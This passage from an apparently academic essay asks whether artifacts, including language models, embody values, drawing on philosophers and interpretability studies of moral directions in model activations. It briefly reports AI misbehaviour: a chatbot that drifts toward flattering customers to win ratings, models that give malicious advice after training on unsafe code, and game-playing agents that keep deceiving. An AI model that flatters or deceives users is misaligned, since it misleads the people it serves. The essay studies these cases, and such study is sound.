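Pitt illustrates his fallback with the football stadium at his own university. The president sees it as a source of prestige, the players see it as a step towards a professional career, and others think it contradicts what a university is for. He asks which of these values the stadium embodies.

Costa and Andrade reply that he has confused people's motives and uses with the artifact's function. A chair is for sitting on, no matter what the carpenter hoped to earn from it or whether someone throws it in a fight. Presumably the stadium is for playing football in front of a crowd. Miller adds that the physical object limits what people can plausibly see in it, since a university could hardly take pride in a dozen dingy bleachers.

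The fallback also requires giving up the strict neutrality thesis, since an artifact that embodies a hundred conflicting values still embodies values. The remaining complaint is that "this artifact embodies values" is an empty claim, because it is true of everything people decide.

Miller answers that artifacts outlast decisions. A prejudice built into concrete stays there when public opinion changes. Software can also be hard to replace. In 2016 the computers that controlled the US nuclear arsenal still dated from the 1970s and used eight-inch floppy disks. Organisations hesitate to replace old programs partly because the people who understood them have left. An engineer who inherits a list of words that a program must never suggest may have nobody to ask why a word is on it. This shows that values in artifacts can matter in a way that passing decisions do not, but it does not reduce the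 number of those values.

Heyndels's own scheme makes that number larger, because he admits that "system function" is an extremely inclusive term. A water bottle on a desk contributes to its owner's sports club and to the global economy. If every contribution brought a value with it, Pitt would be right that the claim is uninformative. Heyndels avoids this by asking for statistical evidence that an artifact contributes to a particular social harm. A critic of a language technology needs to be just as specific, as the campaigners who tested Word's dictionary were.

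### Looking for values in a table of numbers

Pitt's challenge seems to apply even better to a language model than to a bridge. A trained model is essentially a table of billions of numbers, and a person can't learn anything about justice by looking at one of them, such as 0.0173.

Researchers have nevertheless gone looking. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, recorded the activations of several downloadable models on 48 sentences about good deeds and 48 about bad ones. They averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other:

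$$m = \bar{x}_{\text{good}} - \bar{x}_{\text{bad}}$$

The result $m$ is a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a new sentence with activations $x$, they computed the inner product $x \cdot m$, which is larger the further $x$ lies in the "good" direction. For 464 moral scenarios that people had rated in earlier research, the scores correlated with the human ratings.

They then reversed the direction while the model was running. With $\hat{m}$ for $m$ scaled to length one, this amounts to replacing $x$ with

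$$x' = x - 2\,(x \cdot \hat{m})\,\hat{m}$$

which flips the moral component and leaves the rest alone. The models' moral ratings then agreed less well with people's, while their ratings of unrelated matters, such as the sizes of animals, showed no consistent change. So the direction plays a part in producing the ratings and does not merely accompany them.

Activations exist only while a model is running, but other researchers have traced such directions back to the stored table. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) describes how to find the neurons, small units within a layer, whose output weights contribute most to the direction for a given value. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) picks out a few neurons that push towards a value and a few that push against it, and treats the rest as neutral. Pitt wanted a principled way to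 tell a racist number on a blueprint from an innocent one. Something like a procedure for this now exists for language models, although people must first sort the example sentences into good and bad.

Pitt could reply that these researchers have found information about values rather than values themselves. An anthropologist can learn which acts a community condemns without condemning any of them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings that fit this reply. Researchers could identify moral categories from models' activations, but the models' concrete judgements did not always match the abstract principles they stated, and their moral justifications changed depending on who the user appeared to be.

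Cho and colleagues found that some models confuse morality with grammar, which is harder to describe as mere information about values. They asked models to rate how grammatical sentences were, on a scale from −10 to 10. Qwen2.5 7B, a small downloadable model, gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending one's retirement savings on clean water for villages, and −3.77 to an equally grammatical one about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. The correlation between grammar and morality was 0.46 in this model's ratings, compared with 0.05 in human ratings. Intervening on the moral direction corrected the problem. An anthropologist who gave immoral sentences lower grammar ratings would be doing more than recording values. The effect appeared mainly in downloadable models, and the closed models in the study did not show it.

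In Heyndels's terms, the moral direction probably has an unintended function that explains its existence. Nobody designed it, and it presumably arose because it helped the model predict human text, much as natural selection preserved hearts because they pump blood. Its effect on grammar ratings looks like an unintended system function, which would be harmful in a grammar checker built on such a model. Pitt would call this effect a defect that nobody endorsed.

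### Sentences that praise and blame

A language model also differs from a bridge in that it can produce moral judgments. A chatbot asked about a man who mocked his dying brother may well answer that this was cruel. Defenders of neutrality usually reply that the message an artifact carries belongs to its author. The condemnation in a printed sermon is the preacher's, and the paper is neutral. But nobody wrote the chatbot's sentence in advance. The chatbot's developers never saw the sentence, and the people whose text it learned from were writing about other things.

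Pitt could still trace the endorsement back to those people, or he could say that nobody endorses the sentence and that it therefore expresses no value. He would presumably resist saying that the model endorses it, because then an artifact would have a value by his own definition. That definition requires an endorsement to motivate action, which suggests a test. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes roughly such a test. For each scenario, a model first marks which of ten basic values its advice should encourage or discourage. It then writes the advice, once directly and once after four steps of written reasoning, and the researchers compare the advice with the marks. The subtitle, *When Reasoning Fails to Align Values and Actions*, suggests that the advice often didn't match the marks. Even a perfect match would only show that two pieces of text agree, and Pitt could still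 deny that anything had motivated the model.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that a model that learns to imitate human argument also learns the values implicit in it, and that these values guide its answers even when the user does not mention them. The grammar ratings are some evidence for this. But the paper goes too far in concluding that answers must typically be good as well as correct, because people have also written many threats and scams that a model can learn to imitate.

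If Heyndels is right that values are what people endorse, rather than the act of endorsing, a critic does not have to settle whether a model endorses anything. The critic only has to show that the model reliably produces judgements that favour, say, loyalty over honesty, which anyone can check by running it. Pitt's question about where the values are is then easier to answer for a chatbot than for a bridge. But a single sentence proves little, because an operator can instruct the same model to write as a villain who praises cruelty. Investigators must find which judgements recur across many users and instructions, much as Brey looked for the effects that recur across a car's ordinary uses.

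## Three accounts of how an artifact could embody a value

Refuting Pitt's argument does not show that any artifact embodies a value. Critics of the neutrality thesis also have to explain what it means to embody a value, and the same artifact can embody a value under one explanation but not under another. According to the intention account, an artifact embodies a value if it serves that value because people designed it to. According to the affordance account, the values an artifact embodies depend on which actions it enables, whatever its designers wanted. Under the representation account, which covers only systems that make decisions, a system must contain a model of the value and act on it. The philosopher Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio reject all accounts of this kind.

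### Designing for a value

The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes set out the intention account in 2014. By their definition, an artifact $x$ embodies a value $V$ if:

1. designers have designed $x$ for $V$, and
2. the properties they gave $x$ can achieve $V$ or contribute to it, under appropriate circumstances.

The conditions must also be linked, in that $x$ serves $V$ because its designers designed it for $V$. With $D$ for "is designed for" and $C$ for "is conducive to", the definition becomes

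$$E(x,V) \;\leftrightarrow\; \bigl(C(x,V)\ \text{because}\ D(x,V)\bigr)$$

One thing can be true because of another only if both are true, so the formula includes both conditions and the link between them.

The link rules out lucky successes. Suppose a company designs a dictation program to protect privacy by encrypting every transcript, and the encryption doesn't work. But the speech recognition is so poor that a thief could learn nothing from the transcripts. The program protects privacy, as the company intended, but not because of anything the company did for that purpose, so the program does not embody privacy.

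Van de Poel and Kroes's main example is a sea dike. Engineers design dikes to protect people from floods, and a sound dike does so because of that design, so it embodies safety. A bread knife can kill somebody, but it was designed to cut bread, so it does not embody the disvalue of killing. It does not embody health either, although slicing bread may help someone eat well. Tollon (2021) explains in *Artifacts and affordances* that people cannot describe what a dike is for without mentioning safety, whereas they can explain a knife's purpose without referring to health.

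A badly made pacemaker fails the second condition. Its designers wanted to improve patients' lives, but the device does not improve them, so it does not embody well-being.

Van de Poel also discusses a harder case, a recommender system that picks articles or videos for each user. Its designers meant it to serve customers, but it systematically steers users towards people who already agree with them, and so contributes to untruth and a lack of respect. Because nobody designed it to do this, it embodies no disvalue under the definition, though van de Poel concedes that this verdict might seem mistaken.

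### Intended, embodied and realized values

An intended value is one the designers aimed at, and a realized value is one that actually results when people use the artifact. Van de Poel places embodied value between the two, defining it as one that the designers intended and that results if people use the artifact properly.

The pacemaker shows why intended value is not enough. Realized value is not enough either. One crash would not show that a self-driving car is unsafe, because freak conditions or misuse may have caused it. Realized values also become known only once a system is in use, but people would like to check a system against a code of ethics before its release.

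Van de Poel holds that something is of value if there are good reasons to value it, whether or not anybody does. For an artifact to embody a value, those reasons have to come from the artifact itself. Someone who promises to look after a friend's vase has a reason to protect it, but that reason comes from the promise, not the vase. Similarly, good intentions are not enough for an artifact to embody a value, because they belong to the designers. A freak accident is not enough either, because it is mostly due to the circumstances.

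The distinction is also useful for working out what to fix. Imagine a filter that a charity commissions to keep abusive messages out of a children's chat service:

- If the filter works as designed but a school uses it to block questions about puberty, the school should change how it uses the filter.
- If the filter lets abuse through because it knows only American slang, changing how people use it will not help, and the developers must change the design.
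- If it unexpectedly blocks disabled children from describing themselves, the developers may need to add a value, such as fair treatment, to the ones they had in mind.

### Whether intentions can settle the matter

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has two main objections to the intention account, and Tollon endorses both.

One problem is that designers' intentions can't be observed, and inferring them from the finished artifact is risky. A designer might choose wood for its price, feel, local origin or looks. Design documents help if they survive. But Klenk imagines a manufacturer who copies a prototype exactly and records different aims for the copies. Two indistinguishable objects could then embody different values, and somebody would have to decide whose aims count. This problem arises all the time in language technology, because developers build the same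 free word lists and downloadable models into products with very different purposes.

The objection is weaker than it looks as an argument about what embodied values are, because a value can be present even if nobody can tell that it is, as Miller said against Pitt. Historians and courts also routinely infer intentions. The objection is more serious in practice, because van de Poel wants an account that helps people verify whether AI systems respect the values in published codes, and an inspector who has only the system cannot verify what its designers intended.

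Klenk's other objection, which he calls the "original sin" objection, is that embodied values could never change if designers' intentions fixed them. Nobody can alter what someone intended in the past, so an artifact could never gain a new value and could lose its original one only by ceasing to work. Klenk points out that people constantly turn artifacts to new purposes, as when they played religious sermons on portable cassette players or rebuilt ordinary cars as low-riders. Values may change too, so that a feature designers built in for a good reason later looks like a fault.

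Tollon adds that if designers' intentions determine an artifact's values, those values seem to be in the designers' heads, roughly where Pitt located them. But an embodied value can depend on facts outside the object and still belong to it, as the worth of Miller's five-dollar bill does. The intention account also requires the object to do something, as the pacemaker shows.

### What an artifact enables

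Klenk's alternative uses the concept of an affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an animal. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting. But knee height is different for a child and an adult, so an affordance depends on the user as well as the object. It can also depend on what people have learned. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, writes that a chair's shape and stability, together with human bodies and social practices, make sitting natural.

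By his definition, an artifact embodies a value if and only if it gives some group of people $S$, in conditions $C$, an ability $A$ that there is reason to welcome. If there is reason to oppose $A$, the artifact embodies a disvalue. The definition does not refer to the designers' intentions.

Klenk applies this to the AK-47 rifle. The rifle makes it easy for people to kill if they choose to, and there are moral reasons to oppose giving people that ability, so the rifle embodies a disvalue. It would do so even if its designer had wanted only to defend a country. On the intention account, that designer's rifle might well embody national security.

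A defender of neutrality could reply that this still makes the rifle's value depend on its use. Klenk answers that an affordance exists whether or not anybody uses it. He gives the example of Europeans stranded in Greenland who could not hunt with the local tools because they did not know the techniques, even though the tools still afforded hunting. In the same way, an assault rifle in a locked cupboard affords killing, and the ability it provides, rather than any particular killing, counts against it.

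This account avoids both of Klenk's objections to the intention account. Identical objects in identical circumstances embody the same value, and an investigator can find out what an artifact enables by watching and testing. An artifact can gain or lose a value if people's abilities or circumstances change. For example, cassette players let people listen to sermons only once somebody had recorded some.

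But a spoon also affords killing. Klenk cites a 2008 comic film, *The Horribly Slow Murderer with the Extremely Inefficient Weapon*, in which a murder with a spoon takes many years. If every possible use counted equally, the spoon would be as bad as the rifle. Klenk therefore grades affordances by how many people gain the ability, how likely they are to succeed if they try, and how normal the circumstances are in which they would succeed. The rifle scores high on all of these and the spoon close to zero. A rifle drifting in outer space still affords killing but plausibly loses its disvalue, since outer space is not a normal place to use one. Klenk admits that nobody is likely to define "normal" without value judgements, but he hopes people's practical purposes will make its meaning clear enough.

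Klenk has also applied the idea to programs that generate text and images. He argues that they share an affordance he calls "experience-as-real", meaning that they invite people to treat their output as if a person had expressed it. He describes a woman in a café who confides in an old friend, and the friend turns out to be a chatbot. Users can respond this way without believing that a chatbot is conscious. Conversational interfaces, apparent memory and synthetic voices strengthen the tendency, and a company can add or remove each of them.

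He leaves open whether this affordance is valuable. An investigator might establish that a chatbot invites lonely people to treat it as a friend, but whether that is good is a separate moral question. Pitt's defenders could raise the same objection here as against Heyndels.

### Too many values

Van de Poel objects that without a condition about intentions, artifacts would embody too many values. People can misuse almost anything, so almost everything would embody almost every disvalue. A bread knife, for example, affords killing, but he thinks it is plainly wrong to say that it embodies killing.

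Klenk's grading works better for the spoon than for the knife, because people do kill with kitchen knives. On the affordance account, a bread knife probably embodies a slight disvalue along with its more obvious merits. That is not absurd, since British shops may not sell one to a child. A chatbot, though, would have a great many affordances, and a critic who only listed them would face Pitt's complaint about too many values. The critic has to show that an ability is widespread and easy to exercise, and preferably that people lacked it before.

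Van de Poel prefers to keep the condition about intentions and widen the idea of design. He draws on Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, who describe an artifact as a physical structure together with a *use plan*, which specifies how people should use the structure to achieve certain goals. The use plan for a bread knife includes holding the handle and sawing at a loaf, but not stabbing anyone.

Users can follow the original plan or depart from it privately, as when someone opens a tin of paint with a screwdriver. They can also work out a new plan and pass it on to others. Van de Poel counts this as redesign, even if the physical structure stays the same, which answers Klenk's objection about change. When preachers distributed sermons on cassette and told people how to listen to them, they gave the cassette player a new use plan. Under that plan, the player could embody a religious value that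 its manufacturer never considered.

This reply raises a problem. If a criminal forum publishes instructions for writing fraudulent letters with a translation program, the criminals have devised and communicated a use plan, and the program under that plan embodies a disvalue. Each such forum may have its own plan. Van de Poel can say that the disvalue belongs only to the program combined with the criminals' plan, and not to the program as its developers offer it. But then no one can say whether the program embodies a disvalue without specifying a plan.

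Redesign also helps less with harmful side effects that nobody wants, such as those of the recommender system. Van de Poel answers that once the harm occurs systematically, it is no longer enough that designers don't intend it, and they must redesign the system for the opposite value. If they do nothing, he would say that the system fails to embody truth or respect, not that it embodies their opposites.

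This changes what a critic can accuse a company of. Most things fail to embody most values, and nobody criticizes a bread knife for failing to embody truth. The complaint has force only because the company now has a duty, so the criticism applies mostly to the company and little to the software. A critic who thinks something is wrong with the recommender system itself will find the affordance account more natural.

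Tollon accepts the affordance account but thinks it should include more about the people who use artifacts. Two people can walk the same forest path, one to get out of the forest and the other to get home, but the path matters to the second person's life in a way that it does not to the first's. Tollon calls an affordance meaningful, rather than a mere possibility for action, if it connects with a person's concerns, history or commitments. He thinks this is compatible with Klenk's claim that affordances are objective. A glass of water affords drinking even when nobody is thirsty, though it attracts only thirsty people.

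He also grades affordances by force, from inviting to demanding. Designers can increase the force without giving users any new ability. When British employers began to enrol workers in pension schemes automatically, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37 percentage points, although they could have joined before and could still leave. Similarly, a red underline and autocorrect both let a writer accept or reject a correction, but autocorrect makes the change unless the writer objects.

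Force is a useful addition because it explains how two tools that enable the same actions can differ in value. Tollon's illustration is less convincing. He says that an AK-47 demands lethal use more strongly than a small handgun does, partly because its designers made it to be as lethal as possible, whereas the handgun is arguably only for self-defence. This explanation relies on the designers' intentions, which the affordance account was supposed to do without. He could instead have compared how quickly and from how far away the two weapons kill.

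### Systems that contain a model of a value

Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, start from Pitt's own idea that values rank states of affairs and motivate choices. Pitt finds it odd to credit a bridge with values because a bridge makes no choices. But some programs do choose between options, and Swoboda and Lauwaert concentrate on artificial agents, programs that pursue goals without a person directing each step.

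On the representation account, an agent embodies a moral value if it contains a model of that value, uses the model to rank its options and reliably chooses accordingly. For example, if a customer cannot afford a book and is in a shop with no cameras and a distracted shopkeeper, a model of honesty would rank putting the book back above slipping it into a bag.

A cash machine has no such model. It behaves honestly in that it displays the right balance and pays out the right amount, but it only follows instructions about accounts and banknotes. Swoboda and Lauwaert take this example from the philosopher James Moor, who distinguished implicit ethical agents, such as the cash machine, from explicit ones, which represent ethical categories and reason about them. He reserved "full ethical agents" for beings that also have consciousness, intentions and free will. Swoboda and Lauwaert do not claim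 that any program is a full ethical agent.

For evidence, they reinterpret experiments published in 2023 by Pan and colleagues, who used a set of 134 text-based adventure games called MACHIAVELLI. In each game the player reads about a situation, picks one of several actions and learns the consequences only afterwards. In one scene, a masked hunter points a rifle at the player, a friend distracts him, and the player can shoot the hunter, grab his rifle or kick his legs from under him. Pan and colleagues labelled scenes and actions for thirteen kinds of wrongdoing, including killing, stealing, spying and deception, so they could count how often an agent did wrong.

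One of their agents learned by trial and error to collect as many of the games' achievements as it could. It estimated the reward $Q(s,a)$ to expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and it paid no attention to morality. A second version had an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on people's everyday moral judgements, which gave each available action a score for immorality. In outline, the agent then chose by

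$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - p(a)$$

where the penalty $p(a)$ is larger for actions that the conscience scores as more immoral. An action that wins an achievement can therefore still lose to a more decent one.

Swoboda and Lauwaert report that the agent with the conscience behaved better than the agent without it in ten of the thirteen categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. In another comparison, GPT-4 played the games, and one version had written instructions to be altruistic, to avoid lying, stealing and harming others, and not to be greedy. This version did better in twelve categories and marginally worse in deception. The best-behaved version was also instructed not to care about achievements, some of which required bad behaviour, including one for being very mean to a child.

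So both methods mostly worked, although a count of categories doesn't measure how much the behaviour improved. The exception was honesty, which Swoboda and Lauwaert name among the values that AI can embody, but neither method reduced deception. They suggest that the artificial conscience failed here because the labels counted white lies and omissions as deception, while its training examples did not clearly mark these as wrong. That is plausible, but it would mean that the agent's model of honesty differed from the one its judges used.

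The GPT-4 result also suggests that the model embodied the values only in combination with its instructions. The two versions had the same weights and differed only in their instructions, and the model would presumably have played a villain if instructed to be ruthless. It must already have contained a good deal of information about morality to follow such instructions, but that information is equally useful to someone who wants a convincing villain.

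The cash machine raises a more basic difficulty. Swoboda and Lauwaert say that a technology is value-laden if its design gives good reason to expect that its effects will agree with a value. The design of a cash machine gives excellent reason to expect honest balances, probably better reason than anyone has for trusting GPT-4. By that standard, the machine embodies honesty without needing a model of honesty. It is hard to see how Swoboda and Lauwaert can keep the standard and exclude the machine.

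A system can also contain a model of a value and act on it without embodying that value. Cho and colleagues, who traced how moral content influences some models' grammar ratings, also asked models to rate economic value in sentences that mention an everyday object in passing during a good or bad deed, such as a Casio watch on a nurse's wrist during a kidney donation. Ratings from Qwen2.5 7B correlated at 0.73 with morality and only about 0.2 with the objects' retail prices. Reversing the model's moral direction raised the correlation with price to as much as 0.55. Some small closed models made the same mistake to a lesser degree. GPT-5.4 nano's economic ratings, for example, correlated at 0.46 with morality.

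Qwen2.5 7B therefore has a representation of moral goodness that influences its decisions, including decisions about watches, where it should have no influence. To be workable, the representation account would have to add that the representation of a value affects the decisions to which that value is relevant, and people would have to judge which decisions those are.

### Systems that learn

Unlike a dike, which stays roughly as its builders left it, a system that learns may change after it is built. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023) argues that AI systems often take shape more through interaction with their surroundings than through their original design. He attributes this to artificial agents within them that respond to their environment and adjust their own behaviour without human help.

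Van de Poel compares systems whose designers build in an ethical theory with systems that acquire values from their environment. On the intention account, a system of the second kind embodies no values at first, because nobody designed it to embody any. It could acquire disvalues just as easily as values.

An adaptive system can also lose values it once embodied, which van de Poel calls disembodying them. For example, developers might design a customer-service chatbot to be honest and have it keep adjusting itself to customers' ratings. If customers rate flattering answers more highly, the chatbot may drift towards telling them what they want to hear. Once it no longer promotes honesty in normal use, it no longer embodies honesty, even though its developers' intentions have not changed.

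Some researchers hope to prevent such drift by giving systems moral reasoning of their own. Van de Poel doubts this would work, because people do not fully understand their own moral abilities and because making a system more complex tends to create new unintended consequences. He would prefer people to monitor a system throughout its life and store earlier versions they can go back to. He calls requirements such as reversibility and transparency "meta-values" when they apply to how a system evolves.

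A pretrained language model with no post-training is close to a system that picks up its values, since its developers intended only for it to predict text. Cho and colleagues found that moral content overlapped with grammar and price in models' internal activations both before and after post-training, so the overlap can arise without anyone teaching the models about good behaviour. On the intention account, a model that has only been pretrained embodies none of the values it has absorbed, even if researchers can measure which stances it takes.

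Few models are that free of design, though. Developers who remove abusive pages from a corpus to make the model safer have designed for safety, and if the model is safer as a result, it embodies safety to some extent. Post-training is an even clearer case. For systems that nobody designed as a whole, Van de Poel relaxes his definition and requires only that the system serve a value because of components that people designed to serve that value. On this account, a chatbot would embody the honesty its developers aimed for only if the post-training worked, and it would not embody the many attitudes nobody chose that it reproduces from its corpus.

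The representation account leads to nearly the opposite conclusions from the intention account. Swoboda and Lauwaert do not require designers to have intended a value, so a pretrained model might embody a value that it represents and acts on, wherever that value came from. A cash machine designed for honesty embodies honesty on the intention account but no value on the representation account. On the affordance account, the values a pretrained model embodies depend on what it enables people to do, regardless of its origins or internal workings.

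Language models can lose values too, although a chatbot whose weights stay fixed between releases will not drift in the way van de Poel describes. Further training is the greater danger. Cho and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained only to write unsafe code also began to give malicious advice. If the original developers had designed the models to give helpful advice, training in a different skill undid part of that design.

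### A spelling checker that rejects dialect

Suppose a company compiles its spelling checker's dictionary from national newspapers. The checker then underlines "outwith", an ordinary Scottish word for "outside", and "dinnae", which means "don't", when Scottish writers use them. Nobody at the company meant to judge Scottish speech, but one can still ask whether the checker embodies a disvalue, disrespect for people who write in dialect.

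On the intention account, the checker does not embody disrespect for dialect, because nobody designed it for that purpose. But the verdict depends on how one describes the company's aim. If the aim was to help people catch slips, marking "dinnae" is a malfunction, since the writer made no slip. If the aim was to have everyone write the same standard English, the checker is working as planned and embodies uniformity. A defender of dialect might object to uniformity as well, but it is not the same as disrespect, and its supporters would call it a value.

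The verdict could also change over time. Once Scottish writers have complained, the company has an obligation to deal with the problem, and van de Poel would presumably say that the checker fails to embody respect for them until the company does so. If a school then told its teachers to deduct a mark for every red underline, it would give the checker a new use plan. If the school did this to discourage Scots, the checker would embody a disvalue under that plan.

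On the affordance account, the company's innocence is irrelevant. The checker makes it easier to catch real typing errors, which there is reason to welcome. It also makes it easier for an employer to treat a Scottish applicant's letter as full of mistakes, and for the applicant to remove every trace of dialect before sending it. Many people would see reason to oppose the effect on employers, but the effect on applicants is more ambiguous, since some will be glad of it.

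Klenk's definition does not fit this case perfectly, because it concerns what artifacts enable, and the main complaint about the checker is that it discourages something. Writers can still type "dinnae" and ignore the underline. Tollon's idea of force helps here, because a red line under every second word invites the writer to change those words, and autocorrect would exert more force. Klenk's questions about scale also matter. A checker that comes with most of the country's computers affects far more people than one that a few newspaper editors install, and editors may have good reasons to want a standard spelling.

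On the representation account, the checker embodies no disrespect. It compares strings of letters with a list and, like the cash machine, contains no model of dialects, respect or anything else that could rank one writer above another. A checker built on a language model might embody some, because the model has learned from text in which people comment on dialects, often unkindly, and may represent dialect speakers as less educated. To find out whether this affects its corrections, researchers could look for a direction in its activations that separates dialect from standard English, reverse it, and see whether the model still marks "dinnae" as an error. They would still have to distinguish contempt for the dialect from knowledge that "dinnae" is not standard spelling.

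| Account | Does the checker embody disrespect for dialect? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Intention** | No, because nobody designed it for that | A redesign or a new use plan that aims to discourage dialect |
| **Affordance** | Probably, to some degree | Evidence that the underlines make little difference, or a good argument for welcoming their effects |
| **Representation** | No, because a word list contains no model of a value | A language model whose view of dialect speakers influences its corrections |

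People who disagree about whether such a checker embodies a value may therefore agree on every fact about it. Testing which words it flags, as campaigners did with children's names, bears directly on a verdict based on affordances. The test alone cannot overturn a verdict based on intention, because that would take evidence of what the company intended, such as its emails.

The accounts also differ on what happens if the company gives in and adds the missing words out of respect for Scottish writers. On the affordance account, the disvalue shrinks or disappears. On the intention account, there was no disvalue to remove, but the company has now designed the checker for respect, and the checker embodies respect if the new dictionary works. On the representation account, nothing has changed, because the company has only lengthened a list of words.

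## Whether the values lie in the artifact or in the society around it

The intention, affordance and representation accounts imply different conclusions about the Scottish spelling checker, but under all three the question is whether the checker itself embodies a value. Sociologists of technology usually start by studying how the people around an artifact decide what it is for and when it counts as working. Many would say that values belong to a sociotechnical system, which is an artifact together with the people, rules and institutions through which it works. They also reject the neutrality thesis, because they think artifacts help shape what people do and care about.

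### Four ideas from the sociology of technology

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, use the term *interpretive flexibility* to mean that different groups understand the same artifact differently and that there is no single best way to design it. Their main example is the high-wheeled bicycle. Young, athletic men saw it as fast and virile, and builders who shared that view made the front wheel even larger, up to 56 inches on an 1892 model. Women and elderly men saw a machine that could throw its rider over the handlebars if it hit a stone, so other builders lowered the front wheel and moved the saddle back. The flexibility shrinks as the groups come to agree on what the artifact is, a process Pinch and Bijker call closure.

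The sociologist Michael Mulkay argued that it is easy to show that the social meaning of a television varies, but much harder to show that people disagree about what counts as a *working* television. People do seem to disagree about what counts as a working spelling checker. A newspaper editor may think that a checker that marks "dinnae" as an error is working properly, while a Scottish novelist thinks it is broken.

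Madeleine Akrich introduced the idea of a *script* in *Shaping Technology/Building Society*, a collection edited by Bijker and Law (1992). Designers have to guess who will use an artifact and what those people will know and want, and they build it around those guesses. The artifact then assigns roles to its users, as a film script does to actors, although users may refuse to play them. Akrich studied a solar lighting kit that a French government agency sponsored for use in poorer countries. The wires had a fixed length and non-standard plugs, so the kit was hard to adapt to different rooms. The only switch was on the lamp, often out of reach. Suitable tubes and batteries were not sold outside the capital, and the contractor forbade users to call a local electrician. Each choice had a sensible reason, often to stop people from damaging the equipment. Nobody had meant to exclude anyone, but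 together these choices produced a kit designed for someone who would never touch it.

In the same collection, the French sociologist Bruno Latour describes *delegation*, in which people hand a task to a thing. A mechanical door-closer does the work of a porter who shuts the door behind careless visitors. People must then adapt to the thing, since a door with a strong spring will hit anyone who is slow. Latour's car sounds an alarm until he fastens his seat belt, so the car does some of the law enforcement that the police used to do. Microsoft Word's list of obscenities is also a delegation, because it replaces a judgement that a tactful proofreader would otherwise make each time.

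Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, uses the term *co-production* for the way societies form their knowledge and their norms together. *Co-production*, an outline of her work, describes how scientific ideas and their associated artifacts evolve alongside identities, institutions and ways of talking. Spelling is a small example. Schools and publishers settle on a standard, software companies put it into dictionaries, and children then learn from red underlines what counts as correct.

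Some of these ideas are compatible with the view that artifacts embody values. Akrich complains that social constructivism ignores how stubborn objects can be. Latour writes that people have delegated "values, duties, and ethics" to things, which is close to saying that things can embody values. Even Bijker and Law write in their introduction to the collection that technologies "always embody compromise".

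### Johnson and Verdicchio's case against embedding

Johnson and Verdicchio draw a stricter conclusion from this tradition. Their argument, published in 2024, is about artificial intelligence, but they apply its conclusion to every technical artifact. It goes roughly like this:

1. A value is something that a person or group regards as important. People learn social values from one another and keep reinterpreting them.
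2. "AI" can mean computational artifacts, such as programs and the machines that run them, or it can mean the sociotechnical systems of which those artifacts are a part.
3. Values are social and code is not, so nobody can put a value into code.
4. A sociotechnical system does include values, because it includes people. But "embedding" is still the wrong word, since it suggests inserting something fixed.
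5. Therefore people attribute values to a system, because of what it does and how that affects things they care about.

Their example of reinterpretation is respect for persons, which had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people began to think it required doctors to obtain patients' consent before experimenting on them. To illustrate the third step, they imagine a program that stores "male" as 0 and "female" as 1. The digits represent gender only because people have agreed that they do, and people who are neither male nor female may object to the agreement. Bias is even harder to find in code, because it appears only when the program runs and people interpret the results.

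Johnson and Verdicchio discuss a 2019 study by Lambrecht and Tucker of a social network advertisement for jobs in science and engineering. Its wording was deliberately gender-neutral, but the network showed it to fewer women than men. Each time a user loads a page, the network holds an auction whose result depends on advertisers' bids and how likely the user is to click. Suppose an employer bids 60 cents for any viewer, while a cosmetics company bids 80 cents for a young woman and 40 cents for a young man. If clicks are equally likely, only the young men see the employer's advertisement. Lambrecht and Tucker explained their result in a similar way. Companies with products to sell compete hard for young women, which makes them expensive to reach. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the bias came from the program and the advertisers' preferences together, and was not in the code.

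Another case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn habits of speech from other users. Internet trolls coordinated to feed it abuse, and Microsoft shut it down within a day because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Johnson and Verdicchio are willing to call Tay racist, but only if "Tay" includes the people it learned from. They add that Tay changed what "racism" could mean by supplying a new kind of example.

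The remaining case is Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system. Suppose its designers intend it to defend Israeli lives, and at first it stops every missile. Hamas then finds that very large salvos, or rockets with very short flight times, can get through, and people die. The system no longer realizes the value it once did, although its code is unchanged. Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether Hamas has somehow "disembedded" the value. They also point out that others see the same system as a tool of domination or an obstacle to peace.

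Johnson and Verdicchio therefore locate values in human beings, as Pitt does. They differ from him mainly because they recommend studying the artifact and its surroundings together.

### Properties that justify an attribution

Attributing a value to something does not make the attribution correct. Anyone who praised Word's old dictionary for welcoming Irish names would have been wrong, partly because of which words it contained. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that people have reasons for their attributions and that artifacts have characteristics that prompt them. A defender of embodiment can answer that embodying a value just means having those characteristics, which is roughly the affordance account.

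Johnson and Verdicchio object that an affordance is a relation between an artifact and a person, so it cannot be in the artifact. But a property can belong to an object even if it depends on things outside that object. Miller's example is the worth of a five-dollar bill.

A note to Akrich's chapter recounts an example from Latour that poses a problem for the view that artifacts have only the values people attribute to them. At the end of the nineteenth century, a radical Paris city council had the metro tunnels built too narrow for standard trains to prevent private railway companies from taking over the metro. This kept the companies out for seventy years, whichever party was in power. Johnson and Verdicchio could fairly reply that a width is not a value, and that public control mattered only because people cared about it. But someone who holds that artifacts embody values needs only the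 weaker claim that the tunnels' width served public control, and continued to do so after the councillors left office.

The Iron Dome is a weaker objection to the definitions than it seems. Van de Poel requires an artifact to be able to serve its value under appropriate circumstances, so he can say that the system still embodies protection when a freak attack gets through. If the new tactics become normal, the system may stop embodying protection even though its code hasn't changed. This is strange only if an embodied value has to be a fixed part of the code, and neither van de Poel nor Klenk thinks that. Similarly, a filter that blocks abusive words protects people until abusers learn to replace letters with digits.

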